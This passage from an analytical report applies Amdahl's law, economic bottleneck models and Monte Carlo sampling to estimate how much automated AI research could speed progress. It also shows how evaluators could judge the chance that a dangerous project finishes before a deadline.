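AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person. The argument is that anyone who expects SlowCorp to do badly should expect AutomatedCorp to do very well, unless the amount of labour companies have today is somehow special. The thought experiment's inventor guessed that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress, and that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

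SlowCorp has one week for research, while NormalCorp has a year. If an experiment takes two days, SlowCorp can do three in a row and NormalCorp can do about 180. SlowCorp has enough computing power to run as many experiments in total as NormalCorp, but it has to choose nearly all of them before seeing any results. How much progress it loses depends on how often one experiment requires the result of another.

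The comparison with AutomatedCorp is weaker on this point. A real company with researchers 50 times as fast would still have only one calendar year. If its experiments took two days each, it could run about 180 in a row, whereas a company with 50 years could run about 9,000. The two are equivalent only if the real company can make each experiment 50 times shorter by running it on 50 times as many chips. Any experiment with a minimum duration breaks the equivalence, and an evaluator who ignored this would overestimate the speedup.

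Critics also argued that SlowCorp would fail partly because companies have adapted their methods to the time they have. Large training runs take longer than a week, so SlowCorp could not finish one. If every company had always faced this limit, engineers might have developed training runs that use more chips and finish in a day. The length of a training run today is therefore not a hard minimum, and an evaluator who treated it as one might overestimate the length of the critical path.

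Others doubted that extra researchers would add much, because a thousand research groups might arrive at the same 20 insights 50 times each. One pessimistic estimate raises the number of workers to the power of 0.4, so 50 times as many workers would speed up the work only 4.8-fold. AutomatedCorp would still get the full benefit of working 50 times as fast.

The companies also differ in time, staff and quality, so the guesses combine the effects of all three. Isolating the effect of sequence would require changing only the working time. One participant in the debate suggested drawing toy networks of discoveries, some deep and narrow and others wide with many ways around a slow step, to see how each responds to more or faster workers. The inventor doubted that this would add much. Such networks could at least show which shape each side has in mind, but not which shape real AI research has.

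### Bottlenecks in economic models

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much AI could speed up research in a field with a fixed budget. In the model, people do some tasks and machines do the rest, and a parameter θ sets how much the slowest tasks limit overall progress. At θ = −1, overall progress is the harmonic mean of progress on the separate tasks, which is also how Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a computer's parts. Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific fields in which the typical estimate of θ was close to −1.

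About two thirds of research spending goes to people. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they do now, people would still have to do their own tasks, and Jones calculates that progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's formula gives only 1.5 times, because removing a third of the work leaves two thirds of the time.

The figures differ because Jones lets research teams move their money. Once the machines' tasks cost nothing, the whole budget goes to people's tasks, which get 1.5 times as much money and go 1.5 times as fast. Multiplying this by the 1.5-fold speedup from automation itself gives 2.25. This assumes that spending more on a task always speeds it up in proportion. If the remaining tasks form a chain that extra people can't shorten, the gain from moving money disappears, and the ceilings are those in the last column of the table.

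| What AI does infinitely well | Share of original spending on the remaining tasks | Ceiling in Jones's model | Ceiling if more money can't speed up those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machines' tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All of the machines' tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Those and 25% of people's tasks | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| Those and 90% of people's tasks | 1/15 | 225 | 15 |

The gap grows as AI takes over more of the work. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to take over about half of people's tasks in Jones's model, but 85% if money can't speed up the rest. Jones's model describes the shares of tasks and not their order, so it can't show which column is closer to the truth. An evaluator could use both figures as a range, but even the lower one only compares one pace of research with another and doesn't give a minimum time in weeks.

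Jones expects the speedup from AI to differ between fields. AI might speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking. In drug development or particle physics, the need for experiments would limit the speedup. AI research falls in between, since it is largely software work but depends on experiments that take time and computing power.

### Measured acceleration

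Measurements so far show modest gains. An AI 2027 co-author cited a survey from late 2024 in which four researchers at leading AI companies gave a median estimate of 1.15 times the pace without recent AI. Four people's estimates are weak evidence, and AI has improved much since then. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, although tens of thousands of agents were doing research and engineering on its internal platform by then.

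If AI did its share of the work in no time, a speedup below 2 would mean that more than half of the work stayed at the old pace. But an overall speedup does not show why. Suppose a research project used to take 20 weeks, made up of 10 weeks of thinking and 10 weeks of experiments, and AI cuts the thinking to two weeks. The project now takes 12 weeks, a speedup of 1.67. The 10 weeks of experiments could have several explanations:

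| Why the experiments take 10 weeks | What would shorten them |
|---|---|
| Each needs the result of the one before | Better choice of experiments, or shorter ones |
| They are independent but wait for the same chips | More chips |
| They are ready to run but wait for people to approve them | Fewer approvals |

In the first case, the 10 weeks are part of the critical path. In the others, copies with enough chips and no need for approval might finish all the experiments in a week or two. An evaluator who took the speedup of 1.67 as evidence of a long chain would make an unsafe error if the cause was a shortage of chips or slow approvals. AI may also have helped with only some of the thinking, in which case a better model would raise the speedup without changing the order of the steps.

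Research has no fixed finish, so its pace is even harder to relate to a critical path. Jones allows that progress may get harder as a field advances. If so, researchers could do twice as much work as before while the field advances less than twice as fast. Companies also change their goals when they get faster, as Gustafson observed of people with more processors. They may run more experiments or attempt projects they once thought too large, and a measure of overall progress would mix these effects.

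A company could separate sequence from other limits by recording when the last result each experiment needed became available, when the experiment started, and when it finished. The gap between the first two times is waiting that more chips, more copies or quicker decisions could remove. The company could then estimate the critical path by adding up only the running times and the necessary thinking along the longest chain. Suppose ten one-week experiments each use the result of the one before, and each waits another week for chips. The project takes 20 weeks, but with enough chips it would take 10. The researchers would still have to say which earlier results each experiment really needed.

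## How far the speedup limit moves when the estimate is wrong

The speedup ceiling is 1/s, so the same error in s moves the ceiling more when s is small. If an evaluator estimates s at 0.6 and the true value is 0.02 higher or lower, the ceiling is 1.61 or 1.72 instead of 1.67. If the estimate is 0.05, an error of the same size makes the ceiling 14 or 33 instead of 20.

### Small serial fractions

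The slope of 1/s is −1/s², so an error of e in the serial fraction moves the ceiling by roughly

e / s²

If the estimated serial fraction s is wrong by a small amount e, the speedup limit of 1/s moves by about e/s². For an error of 0.02, that is 0.06 at s = 0.6 and 8 at s = 0.05. The formula works well only when e is much smaller than s. At an estimate of 0.05, the limit rises by 13.3 if the true value is 0.03 and falls by 5.7 if it is 0.07. The larger shift is in the unsafe direction, because a serial fraction below the estimate makes many copies more useful than the evaluator thought.

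Halving s always doubles the ceiling, so a given percentage error in s has the same proportional effect whether s is large or small. But a small s is harder to estimate to within a given percentage. In a project with 1,000 weeks of total work, an s of 0.002 means a critical path of two weeks and a ceiling of 500. If one of those weeks is unnecessary waiting that was included in the network, the true ceiling is 1,000.

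The table shows the effect of an error of 0.001. The last column gives the minimum speedup from Amdahl's formula for 1,000 copies that never sit idle while a task is ready.

| Serial fraction (s) | Ceiling | Ceiling if s is really 0.001 lower | Guaranteed speedup with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 3.34 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20.4 | 19.6 |
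| 0.02 | 50 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 111 | 91 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 250 | 167 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 1,000 | 334 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | none | 500 |

If s is below 0.001, the number of copies sets the limit instead. A thousand copies can't be more than 1,000 times as fast as one, so this limit is the same whether s is 0.0005 or 0.0001. With 30,000 copies, the threshold falls to about 0.00003, so an evaluator would need to know s accurately over a much wider range.

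*High performance computing and numerical modelling* (2014) warns that speedups beyond about 100 require extremely small serial fractions, which are sometimes very hard or impossible to reach. It notes that some parts of a program remain serial only because the programmers thought them too unimportant to divide. The same may be true of projects. If 2% of a project looks serial because no team was ever large enough to bother dividing it, someone with thousands of copies would have a reason to do so.

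Trials with small teams can't settle how high the speedup limit is. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested at most five agents, and by Amdahl's formula five agents are 4.2 times as fast as one at s = 0.05 and 4.6 times as fast at s = 0.02. The limits in those two cases are 20 and 50, but the measured speedups would differ by only 11%, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide.

### Why the average ceiling misleads

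An evaluator who is unsure of s can describe it with a probability distribution. A beta distribution suits a share because its values always lie between 0 and 1. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape. Its mean is a/(a + b), and if a is greater than 1, the average ceiling is

average of 1/s = (a + b − 1)/(a − 1)

If s, the fraction of the project that must be done in sequence, follows a Beta(2,18) distribution, its mean is 0.10, which suggests a speedup limit of 10. But the average of the limit, 1/s, is 19. Beta(1,9) also has a mean of 0.10, and its average limit is infinite.

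| | Beta(2,18) | Beta(1,9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of s | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Median ceiling | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| Chance of a ceiling above 100 | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| Chance of a ceiling above 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| Average ceiling | 19 | infinite |

The difference comes from the small chance that s is close to zero. In Beta(2,18), s is below 0.05 in only a quarter of cases, but those cases contribute 60% of the average ceiling. Each time s gets ten times smaller, the ceiling gets ten times larger, but the chance of such a value falls about a hundredfold, so the contribution to the average falls about tenfold.

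Under Beta(1,9), each tenfold smaller range of s is only a tenth as likely, but its ceiling is ten times higher, so the two effects cancel. Values of s between 0.001 and 0.01 add about 20 to the average ceiling, values between 0.0001 and 0.001 add about 20 more, and so on, so the average is infinite. With only N copies, the average speedup is finite but depends on N. If the speedup is the smaller of N and 1/s, it averages 47 with 1,000 copies and 67 with 10,000.

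No real project has a serial fraction (s) of zero, because its longest chain includes at least one task. An evaluator can therefore rule out the highest speedup limits by finding a step that every route requires and nobody can shorten. If that step takes four weeks and the total work is 1,000 weeks, s is at least 0.004 and the speedup limit is at most 250. Without a minimum for s, the average limit depends mostly on the evaluator's choice of distribution, because there is little evidence about values of s below 0.01.

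Murray and colleagues ran into a related problem in their models of cyberattack risk. In two of their nine scenarios, help from AI seemed to reduce the expected harm, partly because AI models standing in for experts gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the skewed baseline ranges. Cutting off the long tail lowered the average even where the typical case had barely changed.

Another way to average is to divide the average time on one processor by the average time on many, as *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (2012) does for search programs whose running time depends on chance. If the total work is known and the sequential fraction follows Beta(2,18), this ratio is 10. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* recommends the harmonic mean for speedups when total running time is what matters, and the harmonic mean of the ceilings here is also 10.

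That is sensible for a program that someone will run thousands of times, because slow and fast runs add up. A dangerous project may happen only once, and the evaluator is worried about the fast case. Under Beta(2,18) there is a 58% chance that the ceiling is above 10, so a reported limit of 10 would probably be too low. It is better to report a range, here 4.4 to 53, with a 5% chance that the ceiling is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

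### Reporting weeks instead of speedup

If the total work T1 is known, the completion time with N copies is, by Amdahl's formula,

T1 × (s + (1 − s)/N)

Completion time is linear in s, so overestimating or underestimating s by the same amount changes the time by the same amount. With 1,000 weeks of total work and unlimited copies, an s of 0.05 gives 50 weeks, while 0.03 gives 30 and 0.07 gives 70. Linearity also means that the average time equals the time at the average s. Beta(2,18) and Beta(1,9) both have an average s of 0.1, so both give an average time of 100 weeks, although the average speedup limit is 19 for the first and infinite for the second.

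Two distributions with the same average time can give very different chances of a fast finish. The chance of finishing within 20 weeks is 5% under Beta(2,18) and 17% under Beta(1,9). An evaluator should therefore report the chance of a fast finish as well as the average time.

Time is also easier to check. *Re-evaluating scaling methods for distributed parallel systems* (2020) quotes an earlier remark that the serial percentage "is not practically obtainable". The paper points out that speedup is a ratio of two measured times, while Amdahl defined the serial share by counting instructions, which can take different amounts of time.

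For a claim about a deadline with unlimited copies, the evaluator needs only the critical path, not s or the total work. Suppose the critical path is 30 weeks, but the total work could be from 300 to 3,000 weeks. The serial fraction s could then be from 0.1 to 0.01 and the speedup limit from 10 to 100, but the project still can't finish before week 30.

Total work matters again if the number of copies is limited, because N copies take at least T1/N to finish. A project with 1,000 weeks of work can't finish in 20 weeks with fewer than 50 copies, however short its critical path. To rely on this limit, an evaluator has to be sure that nobody could get more copies.

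### The chance of beating a deadline

Suppose the evaluator's median estimate of the critical path is 30 weeks, with a 90% interval of 15 to 60 weeks. A lognormal distribution fits these figures. In this distribution the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, so taking half the median time or less is as likely as taking twice the median or more. The standard deviation of the logarithm is

ln(60/30) / 1.645 = 0.421

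because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. A time of 20 weeks is ln(20/30)/0.421, or 0.96 standard deviations below the centre, and 17% of the curve lies below that point. The project therefore has a 17% chance of being possible in under 20 weeks, even though the median estimate is half as long again as the deadline.

The chance of a fast finish depends heavily on the spread of the estimate. With the same median, it would be 5% if the 90% interval were 20 to 45 weeks and 27% if it were 10 to 90 weeks. Experts who give too narrow a range therefore underestimate that chance, even if their median is right.

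An error in the median matters just as much. If every duration on the path is 20% shorter than the evaluator thought, the median falls to 24 weeks and the chance of finishing in under 20 weeks doubles to 33%. In the original case, an evaluator who wants a deadline that the project has only a 1% chance of beating would have to choose about 11 weeks.

### Sampling the whole estimate

A single distribution for the critical path is convenient, but the evaluator still has to get it from somewhere. Monte Carlo simulation can build it from uncertain networks as well as uncertain durations. A full procedure has seven steps:

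1. Fix the outcome, the starting point and the deadline. The outcome should be the smallest one that would count as a catastrophe, and the starting point should credit the team with everything already published or finished.
2. Pick one expert's network at random. For each doubtful link, draw whether it holds, and for each doubtful route, draw whether it exists.
3. Draw a minimum duration for each task. If one cause could make many tasks fast together, draw a shared factor first and multiply the durations by it.
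4. Divide each duration into thinking and waiting, and shorten the thinking by a speed drawn for the AI model.
5. Find the longest chain in each route and keep the shortest of these times. If the copies are limited, also calculate T1/N for each route, use whichever of the two times is longer, and then keep the shortest result.
6. Repeat thousands of times. Report the share of samples that meet the deadline, along with the times that only 1% and 5% of samples beat.
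7. Change or fix the inputs one at a time, and see which of them move that share most.

Step 5 assumes that the team knows in advance which route will be fastest. This assumption is cautious because it can make the estimated time too short. When copies are limited, the result is still only a lower limit on the time, since a real schedule may take longer.

Steps 2 and 3 go further than a simulation that varies only durations. In GAO's *Schedule Assessment*, a schedule risk analysis includes correlation between durations and probabilistic branching, in which some tasks occur in only a share of the runs. An evaluator needs the same tools for links that might turn out to be unnecessary and routes that might turn out to be faster.

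The number of samples also matters when the evaluator is looking for rare cases. If 1% of projects would meet the deadline, 500 samples would contain about five of them, too few to show what they have in common. With 10,000 samples there would be about 100.

### A small example

The seven-task example is small enough to calculate exactly. Suppose the deadline is week 24. B takes 6, 10 or 14 weeks, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, and E takes 8, 12 or 16 weeks with the same chances. The other tasks keep their fixed durations. The evaluator is also unsure about the network. There is a 20% chance that B does not have to wait for A, and a 10% chance that a faster route can replace E with five weeks of work done in parallel.

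| Version of the network | Chance that it is right | Chance of finishing by week 24 |
|---|---|---|
| As drawn | 72% | 6% |
| B does not wait for A | 18% | 19% |
| Faster route for E | 8% | 75% |
| Both changes | 2% | 100% |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives an overall chance of 16%. An evaluator who sampled only the durations would have reported 6%. The average completion time barely changes, falling from 30 weeks to 28.8.

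The evaluator should report the separate rows as well as the 16%. Some of the uncertainty is about how the work will go, and nobody can remove it beforehand. The rest is about facts that more research might settle, such as whether a faster route exists. A policymaker might react differently to a 16% chance than to a 6% chance combined with a small possibility that the project is easy.

Half of all the fast finishes come from the 10% of cases with a faster route for E. To see what would be most worth checking, the evaluator can rule out one possibility at a time and recalculate:

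| What the evaluator rules out | Chance of finishing by week 24 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% |
| B starting without waiting for A | 13% |
| B taking only 6 weeks | 10% |
| A faster route for E | 9% |
| E taking only 8 weeks | 8% |

Two of these possibilities concern E. If the evaluator could rule out both, they would know that the project cannot meet the deadline, so E is the task to study first.

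Murray and colleagues ranked the inputs to their risk models by Borgonovo's delta, which measures how far the distribution of the result shifts once an input's true value is known. They found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty. Because delta covers the whole distribution, an input that mainly affects how late a slow project finishes could rank high, but an evaluator needs to rank inputs by how much they affect the fast finishes.

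The same question arises in economic models of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research AI produces on them per unit of computing power. It then uses data on AI progress to examine which parameters would most help resolve the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion. In its model, the tasks that AI can't do eventually limit the gains from efficiency alone. If those tasks combine with the rest as in Amdahl's formula, and their share is small, small errors in estimating that share again have large effects on the speedup limit.

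### What chip designers found

Computer engineers have studied Amdahl's law with uncertain inputs because they choose a chip's design before they know which programs it will run. In *Estimating and Understanding Architectural Risk*, Cui and Sherwood (2017) assigned probability distributions to the parallel share of a program, the time lost to communication, and the number and speed of the chip's working processor cores. They drew 10,000 sets of values and calculated the speedup for each.

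Increasing the parallel share raised the speedup more than an equal decrease lowered it, as the formula predicts. In one design, the speedup rose by 1.55, from 36.38 to 37.93, when the share was increased, and fell by 1.42, to 34.96, when it was reduced by the same amount. Uncertainty about the parallel share could therefore raise the average speedup.

The effect was small partly because Cui and Sherwood assumed the parallel share was known quite accurately. For a program that was 99.9% parallel, the standard deviation of that share was at most 0.001. An evaluator who is unsure of s by 0.02 would see much larger effects. Cui and Sherwood also found that fewer than 50 data points were enough to approximate the distributions they used, but an evaluator is unlikely to have even that many for a dangerous project.

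They also found that removing the uncertainty from one input sometimes made the result more uncertain, because errors in different inputs had been partly cancelling each other out. This is a reason to recalculate the whole estimate after each change instead of assigning every input a fixed share of the uncertainty.

Cui and Sherwood define risk by how far performance falls short of a target, because a chip designer worries that the speedup will be too low. An evaluator worries that the speedup will be too high, and can borrow the method by instead measuring how far a project finishes ahead of the deadline.

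*Efficient Uncertainty Modeling for System Design via Mixed Integer Programming* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that matched the accuracy of 50,000 random samples with only 95 carefully chosen ones. The method fits a smooth curve to the results, which saves a lot of time when each simulation takes hours. It helps less with a project network, because a computer can find the longest chain almost instantly. The parallel share in the paper's example averaged 60%, so the test gives little evidence of how the method performs at very small serial fractions, where the speedup rises steeply and a smooth curve might miss the rise.

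### Errors that sampling can't reveal

Sampling shows the effects of only those doubts that the evaluator has put into the model. In their shorter article *Architectural Risk* (2018), Cui and Sherwood leave out errors in the model itself, arguing that enough work could in principle remove them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says that its experts' intervals express their uncertainty "within the bounds of the model". For example, an expert who gives a 90% range for E assumes that the team has to do E.

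Taking more samples of the durations doesn't correct for a faster route that the estimate leaves out. In the small example, 10,000 samples of the durations alone would put the chance of meeting the deadline at about 6%, with a sampling error of no more than half a percentage point. If the faster route for E existed, the true chance would be 75%.

A mistake about which tasks depend on which can also shift the estimate far more than any likely error in the durations. The earlier chain of 100 one-week tasks takes 100 weeks on average, with a standard deviation of 10 weeks if the durations are independent. If the second 50 tasks don't actually need the results of the first 50, the two halves can run side by side, and the project takes about 54 weeks on average, including merge bias. Assuming the total duration follows a bell curve, a simulation of the original chain would have given about a two-in-a-million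 chance of finishing that early.

The number of mistakes in a network is therefore a poor guide to its quality. GAO's *Standard Quantitative Measurements for Assessing Schedule Health* sets no pass mark and gives more weight to the severity of errors than to their number, because any error could affect the reliability of the whole schedule.

Some links between tasks hold only part of the time. *Increasing the Degree of Parallelism Using Speculative Execution in Task-based Runtime Systems* (2018) deals with programs in which a task has to wait because an earlier one might change its data. The computer can start the later task anyway and keep the result if the data did not change. Suppose five equally long tasks come one after another, and each of the first four has a 10% chance of changing the data. By the paper's formula, starting tasks early makes the whole set 2.6 times as fast on average.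 In 66% of cases nothing changes, and all five finish in the time of one. A network that showed the five tasks as a chain would give a serial fraction of 1, whatever durations the evaluator drew.

AI research is a larger example. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress could become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation if no other bottleneck emerged. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. But they note that training runs can take three months or more. If each year's worth of progress required one 13-week training run, the pace could not rise more than fourfold.

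This limit changes only moderately with the length of the training run, from 5.2 for a 10-week run to 3.3 for a 16-week run. Whether each step forward needs a long run at all matters far more. Chan and colleagues mention that developers might avoid long runs by continuing to improve the same model after its main training, or by making training more efficient. They say it is unclear how far these methods can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes limit progress. An evaluator who sampled only the length of training runs would be assuming that each step needs a long one, and would leave out the most important uncertainty.

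The best response is to put doubts about the structure into the model with a probability, as in the small example, and to update that probability as evidence comes in. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which combine an expert's initial judgement with new data. Suppose a red team searches for a faster route for E and finds none, and that it would have found an existing route half the time. The chance that such a route exists then falls from 10% to

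(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%

The overall chance of finishing by week 24 falls from 16% to 12.5%. The search removes less than half of the danger from the missing route, because a red team that misses half of all routes provides only weak evidence that no such route exists.

The initial 10% is a guess, and nobody can give a reliable probability for a method that nobody has thought of. Evaluators can work backwards from the deadline instead. With B at 10 weeks and the network as drawn, E starts in week 14 and G takes the last four weeks, so the project meets a 24-week deadline only if E takes six weeks or less. They can then ask specialists whether anyone could get E's result within six weeks by any method, which is easier to answer than how likely an unknown method is.
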